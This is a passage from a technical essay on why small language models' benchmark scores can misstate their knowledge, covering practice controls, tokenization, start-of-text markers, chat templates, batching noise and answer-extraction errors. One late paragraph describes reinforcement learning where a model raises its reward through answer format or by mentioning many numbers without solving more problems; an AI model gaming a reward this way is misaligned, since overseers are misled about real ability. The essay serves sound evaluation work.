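A model that scores at chance before practice and 58% afterwards may have had the knowledge it needed all along. It may also have learnt some of the answers during practice, or learnt to spot right answers by their wording. All ten OLMo-1B checkpoints had the same practice, but the later ones scored better, so the practice questions alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that earlier knowledge played some part. Likewise, after all 56 models had practised, the amount of computing used in their ordinary training still closely predicted their scores. However,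 a stronger model may also learn more from the same questions, so neither result rules out new learning.

Practice also seems to have taught the model more than how to use letters. Its scores kept rising with the number of SWAG examples, up to 50,000, the most Bunn and colleagues tried, which seems more than it would need to learn to use four letters. The 19-point difference on HellaSwag between SWAG and SciQ practice also suggests that SWAG practice helped with that kind of question in particular. The wrong endings in both SWAG and HellaSwag are machine-written, so the model may have learnt to recognise such text.

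The most direct control for separating these explanations is practice material unrelated to the test. For example, an evaluator could train a model only to match colours to letters, then test it on science. The practice questions contain no science, so a higher science score would have to come from better use of the format. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether software agents learn from practice on business tasks, warns that when practice and test are too alike, gains may come from reusing a template, and when they are unrelated, a lack of gains doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

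Holding out subjects is a compromise between the two. The model might practise on history and law questions and then take a test in chemistry and biology, so that the format and style stay the same while the facts differ. Bunn and colleagues' SciQ practice doesn't hold out the subject of ARC-Easy, since both cover school science. This is less of a problem for the 15-point gain over raw cloze scoring that the same practice gave on CommonsenseQA. Evaluators should also search for practice questions that repeat a test fact in other words.

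A third control uses invented facts that the model cannot have learned. The evaluator makes up 500 people, assigns each a birthplace at random from four towns and asks where each was born. A practised model should still score about 25%, and a score well above 29% would mean that the questions contain clues to the answers. If the evaluator then states each birthplace in the prompt and asks again, a model that can bind letters to options should score close to 100%. Comparing the two versions shows whether the model learned binding from practice without also learning to exploit accidental clues. To check separately for clues in the real test, the evaluator can remove the questions and score the model on the options alone, before and after practice.

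Scoring the model by cloze before and after practice takes little extra work. If practice taught the model new facts, its cloze score should tend to rise along with its letter score. If only the letter score rises, the gain is more likely to come from learning the format.

Another approach limits how much the model can learn. The AI company Aleph Alpha describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only ten small vectors for about 80 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, these vectors are equivalent to about 0.0006% of its size. Aleph Alpha says this teaches the model the format of a test without changing its knowledge. So few numbers could not store many separate facts. But the vectors are trained on questions from the test's own training set, so the model could still learn a general habit, such as favouring a certain style of answer. The controls with invented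 facts and missing questions would help detect that.

Practice doesn't necessarily remove position preference either. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that models still show this preference after fine-tuning, and attributes it mainly to weak symbol binding. Evaluators therefore need to reorder the options both before and after practice.

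### When a model still fails after practice

A low score after practice is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score before it, but only if the practice worked. After SWAG practice, OLMo-1B scored 35.3% on ARC-Easy, but this was weak evidence that it lacked knowledge of school science. It also scored only 67% on four-option Colors, so it was still often failing to name the letter of an answer printed in the prompt. After SciQ practice, the same checkpoint scored 58.3% on ARC-Easy.

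A model that passes the copying task can still score below its ability in the letter format. After SciQ practice, the model scored 33.5% on HellaSwag, and SWAG practice raised that score by another 19 points. An evaluator who stopped after SciQ would have attributed the low score to HellaSwag's difficulty. On PIQA, no practice set brought the letter score up to the raw cloze score of 73.4%.

In safety research, evaluators sometimes treat a model's score after fine-tuning as the most it can achieve. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model's performance after fine-tuning in one prompt format isn't a useful upper bound on how well it might do when given the same information in another format.

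The case that a model lacks the knowledge or reasoning a test requires is strongest when several methods fail together. The model should still score at chance after practising on questions of the same type, even though it can name the letter of an answer stated in the prompt, including a long one. Its cloze scores should be no better than those the same scoring rule gives with the questions removed. It also helps if the same practice has raised the scores of similar models, because this shows that the practice can work.

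## Tokenization and other details of the input

Even with a sensible format and scoring rule, an evaluator can lower a model's score through details that are easy to miss, such as a space before a letter, a missing start-of-text marker or the way the software groups questions. Evaluators need to know whether such a detail pushes scores in one direction or only makes them less repeatable.

### Two tokens for one letter

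Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as separate entries in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. This affects even a very plain prompt:

```
Question: What is Earth's core mainly made of?
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

Each letter in the list starts a line, so the model receives the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". After "Answer:", text normally continues with a space and then a letter, so the scorer compares " A", " B", " C" and " D", none of which appears in the prompt. To answer correctly, the model must link iron to "B" and also have learnt that "B" and " B" are the same letter. Solved examples make this easier because each one ends with a line such as "Answer: C", which contains the version with the space.

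Gu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by putting a space before each letter in the list, so that " B" appears there too. With the tokenizers of Llama 2 and OLMo-7B-0424, they show that the extra space makes the letter in the list the same token as the letter after "Answer:". This evidence doesn't establish that scores improve.

Another way to make the labels in the list match the ones being scored is to leave the list unchanged and end the prompt with a space, so that the scorer compares "A", "B", "C" and "D". But a space and the letter after it normally form one token, so this prompt ends partway through a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that such prompts significantly lowered accuracy in every model tested, though its prompts ended inside longer stretches of text.

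*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2025) measured the effect of both choices on MMLU. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Letter in the list | End of the prompt | Tokens compared | Same as in the list? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "D." | "Answer:" and a space | "D" | Yes | 61.47 |
| "D." | "Answer:" | " D" | No | 63.93 |
| " D." | "Answer:" and a space | "D" | No | 61.89 |
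| " D." | "Answer:" | " D" | Yes | 63.25 |

Leaving out the final space raised accuracy by about 1.9 points on average. The two prompts with matching tokens scored about half a point lower on average than the other two. The model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at its input, may explain why matching did not help. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, "D" and " D" have a similarity of about 0.6, while "D" and another letter with a space have about 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B therefore represents the two forms of a letter similarly from the start. A weaker model might depend more on matching tokens, but this comparison covers only one model, which handles lettered options well.

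### The space after "Answer:"

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two endings on 15 models with 2.7 billion to 72 billion parameters. All 15 scored higher on MMLU when the scorer treated the space as part of the letter's token. These are the results for the ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
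| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25 | 38.88 | 1.63 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 59.70 | 60.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38 | 70.99 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28 | 68.73 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 1.80 |

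The average gain was 1.2 points for these ten models and 0.5 points for the five larger ones. The direction was consistent, so this is a bias; random variation would have lowered some of the scores. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' full results, however, the largest change on any test was for a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 63.3% and 75.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

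Small biases can still change rankings. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.4 points on MMLU when the space was in the prompt, but trailed by 0.6 when the space was in the letter's token. Among the small models, Gemma 3 4B overtook its instruction-tuned version.

The gain for GPT Neo 2.7B is statistically significant, but it only took the model from slightly below chance to a score that guessing could produce, so correcting the space did not reveal any knowledge. Spacing also can't explain the near-chance letter scores in Gu and colleagues' comparison of 15 base models. The prompts in that comparison already used the favourable spacing, with a space before each listed letter and none after "Answer:", and they included five solved examples.

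Solved examples reduce the effect but don't remove it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain fell from 2.5 points with no examples to 1.9 with five. When the model reasoned in writing before giving its answer letter, the gain was 0.5 points and no longer significant.

Some other changes to a prompt matter far more. Listing the options before the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 16 points with either ending. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues for accuracy differences of as much as 80% from formatting and the choice of examples. Such extremes are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary rewordings. Gu and colleagues found that their own rewordings barely changed scores, and they expect larger differences from unnatural prompts, such as those with rare symbols as labels.

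### The start-of-text marker

Many models are trained on text that always begins with a special marker token. If the evaluation software omits this token, the first token of the question takes its place, and some models perform much worse.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains how a model comes to depend on the marker. An attention head has to distribute its attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, from which they copy very little, so the current state stays almost unchanged. If a model always saw the marker first during training, removing the marker takes away this default target, and the heads mix information from different tokens too freely.

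The study trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without the marker and measured their average loss in predicting the next token of new text:

| Training | Loss with the marker | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker always first | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| No start marker | 2.69 | 2.70 |

In the first row, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 7% to 0.05%. The study did not include question-answering tests, so it doesn't show how many points such a model would lose, but a model that predicts ordinary text this badly is unlikely to score well in any format. An evaluator who didn't notice the missing token could then attribute the low score to a complete lack of knowledge.

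The models in the second row did equally well either way. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise found little difference in test scores between models trained with the marker and models trained without it. For example, after the longer of two training runs, they scored 39.2% and 40.3% on ARC-Challenge. The test needs to match the training, and developers of open models follow no common practice, so the evaluator has to check each model. Gu and colleagues' standard requires the marker for models that need it, such as Gemma.

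Reliance on the first token seems to grow with model size. By the study's measure, the first token served as an attention sink for 46% of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. Omitting the marker is therefore a serious error for some models, but there is no sign that it penalises small ones in particular.

### Chat templates

A *chat template* wraps a prompt in markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models learn to answer inside such a template, but evaluators don't always use one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied it to the instruction-tuned models they tested and placed "Answer:" at the start of the reply. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) scored multiple-choice questions as plain text even for instruction-tuned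 models, because a cloze score requires each option to continue the prompt directly.

Adding the template can raise or lower a score. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested models on questions with varying numbers of random documents. For Llama 2, the template lowered accuracy substantially, to 9.1% with no documents and 22.9% with 14. The length limit cut off 54% and 69% of the wrong answers, respectively. Many began with a phrase introducing the answer and stopped before giving it.

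The template raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5% with no documents, but lowered it from 67.9% to 35.2% with 14 documents. When the researchers kept the template and allowed longer answers, accuracy was 77.7% with no documents and 80.8% with 14. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the length limit, which had suited the shorter replies the model gave without the template.

Answer formats and length limits can also make a change to a model look like better reasoning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines a technique that skips or repeats some of a model's layers. With an earlier study's prompt, choosing the layers for each question helped Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B only by repairing the format of their answers. In another setup, which cut answers off after 50 tokens, one fixed choice of layers raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at one difficulty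 level of a mathematics test from 16.6% to 33.5%. The paper attributes this gain to the model answering before the cut-off rather than reasoning better.

Letter scoring reads only one token, so a length limit can't cut answers short. The results for written answers therefore don't show whether a template would raise or lower a small model's letter score. An evaluator can find out by running the same questions with and without the template.

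### Numbers and unusual splits

Numbering the options from 1 to 4 removes the leading-space problem for some models. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it, so the digit is the same token everywhere. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with either ending. OLMo-7B-0424's tokenizer joins the space to the digit, so numbers have the same problem as letters for that model.

In arithmetic tests, a tokenizer might keep a longer number such as 1234 whole, split it into "123" and "4", or separate all four digits. If it splits the number into "123" and "4", the model has to work out that the "3" stands for tens. If a model adds badly for this reason, its low score is fair, because the tokenizer is part of the model and will cause the same errors in use. The evaluator is responsible only for choices such as whether to write "12+7" or "12 + 7", which can change the tokens without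 changing the sum.

*TokSuite* (2025), a benchmark that includes basic arithmetic, is designed to separate the effects of tokenizers from missing ability. It keeps only questions that more than 70% of its models answered correctly, then alters how the questions are written. A model that answers the original question correctly but fails the altered version is unlikely to lack the knowledge.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) shows how much a bad split can lower accuracy. The study gave three instruction-tuned models the same text, tokenized normally, split at random places, or split into single characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

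| Model | ARC-Challenge: normal / random / characters | MMLU: normal / random / characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.4 / 84.6 / 83.8 | 71.7 / 68.0 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2 / 62.1 / 53.8 | 68.2 / 56.6 / 44.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 77.0 / 39.6 / 32.4 | 59.5 / 43.2 / 30.4 |

On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell most of the way to chance, while Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost less than 3 points. No ordinary evaluation splits text this badly, but the results show that models of similar size can differ greatly in how much they depend on the usual tokens, so a correction measured on one model may not apply to another.

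### Batches, padding and 8-bit loading

To save time, evaluators run several questions together in a *batch*, and the software adds filler tokens, called *padding*, to make them equally long. Although neither should affect an answer in principle, both can change how the computer groups its calculations, which slightly changes how it rounds numbers. Gu and colleagues note that this can reverse a choice between two options with almost equal scores.

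Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging a batch changes a model's answers much more often when the model runs at reduced precision. Six instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered the same 500 two-option questions in four batch arrangements. Each model ran at float16, a standard 16-bit precision, and with LLM.int8(), a common way of loading a model in 8-bit form to save memory. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% at float16. Repeating the same arrangement changed none, so an evaluator who checks a result by running it again unchanged will not notice the problem.

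In three of the models, padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.4% at float16. The 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, and this rounding turns tiny numerical differences into different choices. Keeping the intermediate results at 16 bits reduced the effects to the float16 level. With NF4, a 4-bit method that compresses only the weights, at most 0.4% of answers changed.

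Changed answers need not change the score much. On a two-option test, each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If 32 of 500 answers (6.4%) change and both directions are equally likely, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √32 ≈ 5.7 answers, or 1.1 points. At float16, where at most 3 answers change, the same calculation gives about 0.3 points. Such shifts are noise and can't keep a capable model's score at chance, although picking the best of several arrangements would bias the score upwards.

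The noise matters more in comparisons of individual answers. Rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as switching from float16 to 8 bits did, depending on the model. When an evaluator counts the questions a model loses in 8-bit form, batching may therefore have caused the losses. Written answers are even less stable. When the researchers shuffled the prompts for SmolLM2-1.7B, 92% of its replies stayed identical at float16, but only 4% did at 8 bits.

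## Reading answers out of generated text

Letter scoring and cloze scoring always yield an answer, because the evaluator compares a fixed set of options. When a model writes its answer as text, the evaluator has to extract it, and can miss a right answer or credit a wrong one. Suppose three models answer this question: "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The right answer is 39. The strict pattern in the table accepts only a number that follows the words "The answer is", while the last-number rule takes the last number in the text.

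| Invented output | Strict pattern | Last-number rule | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 9 = 39, so Mia has 39 left." | Nothing found: wrong | 39: right | 39: right |
| "The answer is 39, because she gave away 9." | 39: right | 9: wrong | 39: right |
| "Mia still has all 48 pencils, not 39." | Nothing found: wrong | 39: right | 48: wrong |

The strict pattern misses the right answer in the first output and gives a total of one out of three. The last-number rule gives a total of two out of three, the same as the human reader, but marks two of the three outputs incorrectly. Evaluators checking a rule need to compare individual marks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

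### How marking errors change a score

Two numbers describe a rule's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the rule marks right. *Specificity* is the share of wrong or missing answers that it marks wrong. The expected score is then

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly, a rule with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 will credit 70% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. These add 35 points and 1 point to the score, so the measured accuracy is 36%, 14 points below the true figure.

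An evaluator can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This requires someone to read a sample of each model's outputs and estimate both numbers for that model, because a rule's sensitivity depends on how the model phrases its answers.

The same rule overstates the accuracy of a very weak model. At a true rate of 2%, the measured rate is 3.4%, because there are few right answers to miss and many wrong ones to credit by accident. With these values, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 6.25%.

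Accidental credit matters most for rules that search the whole response. In *EasyMath*, Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) tested 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters on everyday mathematics. On most questions, they counted a response as right if any expression in it matched the right answer. From the content of the questions, they estimated that about 4.2% of wrong responses would mention the right answer by chance. Correcting for this lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score only from 74.9% to 73.9%, but accidental credit at the same rate would account for more than half of Pythia-160M's score of 6.8%. The estimate is rough and can't hold for every model, because Pythia-14M scored 1.85%, less than half of what accidental credit alone should have given it.

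### Answers that a model never gave

Sometimes a program finds no answer because the response doesn't contain one. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had people read 1,000 responses from eight instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and the models could write up to 512 tokens. The readers found no valid answer in 58 responses:

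| Reason | Responses |
|---|---|
| Contradictory reasoning or several answers | 23 |
| Ran out of tokens | 15 |
| Didn't engage with the options | 12 |
| Declined to answer | 6 |
| Gave the wrong letter for an option's text | 2 |

In one contradictory response, the model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "Africa". A better extraction rule would not have helped with any of these 58 responses. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 29 of 250 responses had no valid answer, compared with 5 of 250 when the prompt required a fixed format.

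The two wrong letters are symbol-binding failures in generated text, as when a model calls Paris option A when it is option C. They were rare here, but a reader can spot one only if the model writes the option's text beside the letter.

A model can run out of tokens because the evaluator set the limit too low or because the model repeats itself until it reaches the limit. In the second case, more tokens are unlikely to help, and the failure is the model's own. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the three 8-billion-parameter models left their working unfinished on 6.2% to 6.8% of MMLU questions, and Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did so on about 3%, mainly because of repetition.

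A loose rule can hide such failures. For Qwen3-8B, a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter as the answer found one in all but 4.4% of the unfinished outputs and marked 42.1% of the unfinished outputs right. Some of these letters may have come from options the model was still considering.

### Free reasoning and readable answers

Molfese and colleagues also measured how well three automatic methods agreed with the human readers. The first tries 18 text patterns in order, such as "Answer: A" and "correct answer is A", and takes the first match. The second is letter scoring. The third uses xFinder, a pair of models with 8 billion and 500 million parameters, trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

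| Method | Free answer | Step by step | Fixed format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Second human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods do worse when the model writes freely, while people still agree almost perfectly. Demanding a fixed format makes answers easier to find, but it also leaves less room for reasoning. These are the models' scores on MMLU-Redux, in per cent, by text patterns and then by xFinder:

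| Instruction-tuned model | Step by step | Fixed format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.8 / 44.9 | 44.2 / 44.3 | 47.7 / 47.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 45.2 / 46.7 | 44.5 / 44.7 | 47.4 / 47.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (under 4B) | 70.1 / 70.9 | 67.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 69.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (under 4B) | 70.2 / 70.8 | 65.4 / 65.8 | 68.6 / 68.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.7 / 43.7 | 43.1 / 43.3 | 48.5 / 48.7 |
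| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 53.0 / 58.0 | 57.4 / 58.1 | 59.5 / 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 / 75.8 | 72.1 / 72.1 | 74.0 / 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 / 71.6 | 66.8 / 66.8 | 68.8 / 69.8 |

When answers are extracted with text patterns, Llama-3.2-1B appears to score more than 5 points lower with step-by-step reasoning than with the fixed format, but with xFinder the difference almost disappears. Averaged over the eight models, both prompts score about 58% with text patterns, while reasoning scores 2.4 points higher with xFinder. An evaluator who relied on text patterns would have concluded that these models gain nothing from reasoning on average.

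The error varies between models. Scores from the patterns and from xFinder differ by 5 to 6 points for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but by at most 1.5 points for the other five models. Comparisons that use the patterns therefore put those three models at a disadvantage because of how they phrase their conclusions.

Solved examples largely avoided the trade-off. With them, the models gave answers that both methods could extract, and the average score measured by xFinder was the highest, at 60.7%. On science and mathematics questions, however, Molfese and colleagues found that the models tended to do best when they could write freely.

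### Extractors that supply the answer

A model used to extract answers can introduce errors by solving the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder, an extraction model, invented responses that said only that one of the options was right and easy to identify. It should have reported no valid answer. On MMLU-Redux questions, the 8-billion-parameter version named an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were right. A model that gave only such responses could therefore have scored about 40%.

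Both versions of xFinder also missed most responses that argued for one option and then chose another. The larger version flagged 1.9% of them as invalid, and the smaller flagged 0.6%.

Such responses are much less common in ordinary testing, so the effect on real scores should be far smaller, but more than a tenth of the step-by-step responses in the human sample had no valid answer. Part of the 6 points that Llama-3.2-1B gained under xFinder may come from responses that a person would have rejected. This error is especially likely to affect small models when the extractor is more capable than the model being tested.

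### When the first letter and the written answer differ

Letter scoring avoids extraction, but the letter it gives may not be the one the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) concludes that scoring by the first token heavily misrepresents the written answers of instruction-tuned models. It also finds that first-token scores are more sensitive to prompt wording and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example where Llama2-7B-Chat's most probable letter contradicts its written answer, and reports that written answers generally scored higher on MMLU.

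Later results from Molfese and colleagues show that the mismatch depends on the prompt. Letter scoring agreed well with human readings of the text when the prompt demanded a fixed format, but kappa fell to 74.7 when the prompt left the format free. If the four letters are about equally common, that means the two methods disagreed on about one response in five. The eight models' average accuracy with the free prompt was still similar under letter scoring (58.2%) and xFinder (59.7%), so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out.

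For an instruction-tuned model, the written answer is usually better evidence of what a user would see. But it isn't the better measure for every model, because some small models, including six that Khatun and Brown tested, mostly write text from which no usable answer can be extracted.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose having the model extract the answer from its own output. They give it the original question and that output, followed by "Answer:", and switch off its reasoning mode. On multiple-choice tests, this is therefore letter scoring after the model has reasoned.

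They compared this with several extraction rules on GSM8K, a test of math word problems. The strict and flexible rules come from EleutherAI's testing program. The third looks for the format the prompt requested, and the fourth accepts many variants of "the answer is". Scores are in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
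| Flexible pattern | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 | 33.3 |
| Requested format | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
| Variants of "the answer is" | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| Restated answer | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 |

The R1 models are 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1. R1-Llama-8B scores zero under the strict pattern but 76% when it restates its answers. Readers would doubt a score of zero from such a model, but they could believe the score if the rule missed only a third of its answers.

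Restating also raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model. Jo and colleagues note that restating ranks the three Qwen3 models by size, which the rules did not. This is weak support, because choosing a method for giving the expected ranking assumes what the test is supposed to measure. Their human check is better evidence. They labeled 300 MMLU outputs on which restating and extraction disagreed, and the restated answers matched those labels far more often than the extracted ones.

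Restating might also give the model another chance to solve the problem. Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters by having other models restate the answers. Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% on MMLU when it restated its own answers and 86.3% when Qwen3-0.6B restated them. Qwen3-0.6B could hardly reach that score alone, so it must mostly have been reading the answers from the text. But the score of R1-Llama-8B rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated its answers, so a stronger model can evidently add some ability of its own. Jo and colleagues recommend having the model under test restate its own answers.

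Even then, the restated answer can differ from the one the model wrote, and the method supplies an answer when the model never finished reasoning. The score therefore measures the model plus an extra step, which doesn't help a user who sees only the original output.

### Marking mathematics

Mathematical answers are harder to mark because the program must recognise different ways of writing the same value. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, developed a checking program called Math-Verify to do this. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company found its leaderboard's original marking of mathematics was broken, and used Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted. It had to rescore every model because a faulty rule doesn't lower all scores equally.

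Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, show that the effect can be uneven. They graded the same outputs on Math-500, a set of 500 advanced problems, with both a standard rule-based grader and Math-Verify. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts was right. Scores are percentages, and the gain is the instruction-tuned score minus the base score.

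| Model | Rule-based: tuned / base | Gain | Math-Verify: tuned / base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0 / 75.0 | +3.0 | 79.0 / 73.8 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.2 / 72.0 | +14.2 | 81.8 / 70.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 67.2 / 29.0 | +38.2 | 64.2 / 33.6 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 / 85.8 | −12.4 | 83.0 / 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 / 88.8 | −10.8 | 84.4 / 85.2 | −0.8 |

Munjal and colleagues highlight a discrepancy of up to 10.8 points, which is the gap between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B under the rule-based grader, not the grading error for a single model. That gap nearly disappears under Math-Verify. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the gap is 12.4 points under the rule-based grader and vanishes under Math-Verify, because changing the grader raised the tuned version's score by 9.6 points and lowered the base version's by 2.8.

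Math-Verify makes mistakes too. In examples the researchers checked by hand, it failed to match two LaTeX commands that both print ¼, though the rule-based grader matched them. Both graders rejected a plain "C" where the answer key had "(C)" in LaTeX. The comparison between base and tuned models also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers sampled and extracted answers differently for the two groups.

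Counting the best of 20 attempts makes it more likely that a model gets credit for a problem it can't solve. If a grader accepts 2% of incorrect answers and its errors are independent, a model that gets a problem wrong all 20 times still has a 33% chance of getting credit for it. In practice, graders tend to repeat their errors on similar attempts, so the chance should be lower, but this is another reason not to assume that automatic marking always understates ability.

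### Numbers in other languages

Number formats can make a model appear unable to do mathematics in a particular language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, audited MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. The usual extraction rule treats a dot as a decimal point, so it reads "2.000", a common way to write two thousand in French, as 2. It also can't handle answers in Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues repaired the extraction rule and corrected faulty translations and ambiguous questions, then measured the effect of each change separately. The smallest model in the audit whose size is stated has 12 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

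| Model and language | Original | New extraction only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | 74.0 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, French | 79.2 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |

Gemma 3 27B originally scored much lower than the smaller Gemma 3 12B on mathematics in Bengali because it more often wrote its answers in numerals that the answer-extraction rule couldn't read. Correcting the questions alone did not improve its score.

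For the strongest models, the differences between languages almost disappeared after both repairs. Gemma 3 12B still scored 11.6 points lower in Bengali than in English, so part of its original 20.4-point gap was probably real. The new rule takes the last number in the response, with some adjustments for how prices are written. Peter and colleagues say it worked well here but should be revised for other tasks.

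### When training improves the format

Marking errors can also distort estimates of how much training helps. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program marks the model's answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. If the program accepts a number only inside a particular tag, the model can earn more reward by using the tag more reliably, without solving any more problems.

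The formula for the measured rate shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems both before and after training, and the rule's specificity stays at 0.98. If training makes the answers easier to find and raises the rule's sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.95, the measured rate rises from 36% to 48.5%. The entire 12.5-point gain would come from format. A small model that rarely follows the requested format at the start can gain the most this way.

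If a looser reward gives credit whenever the right number appears anywhere in the response, training can favour responses that mention many numbers. A larger share of wrong answers then gets credit as training proceeds, so measured accuracy can rise even if the model solves fewer problems.

For this reason, an evaluator should mark the outputs from before and after training with a rule that played no part in the reward. Reading a sample from each stage by hand would show whether sensitivity or specificity had changed. Reporting how often the rule found no answer also helps. If that share falls from 40% to 5% while accuracy among the answers it finds stays the same, the gain is probably mostly in format. The new format may still be useful to software that reads the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model has improved at mathematics.

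## Safety evaluations of small models

A formatting or scoring error usually makes a small model look less capable than it is on a science test, but on a safety test it can make the model look either safer or more dangerous, depending on which answer the test counts as safe. The table shows how a hypothetical model would score if it answered A to every multiple-choice question.

| Test | Position of the answer that counts | Result | How the model looks |
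|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a true answer over a false one | True answer always first | 100% true | Truthful |
| The same test with the options reversed | True answer always second | 0% true | Untruthful |
| Hazardous knowledge, four options | Spread evenly | 25% correct | Ignorant, and therefore safe |
| Social bias, three options, where "unknown" is right | Spread evenly | 33% "unknown" | Prejudiced |
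| Giving in when a user objects | Any | 0% | Immune to pressure |
| Opinion survey | "Agree" always first | 100% "agree" | Strongly opinionated |

### The same safety tests by letter and by cloze

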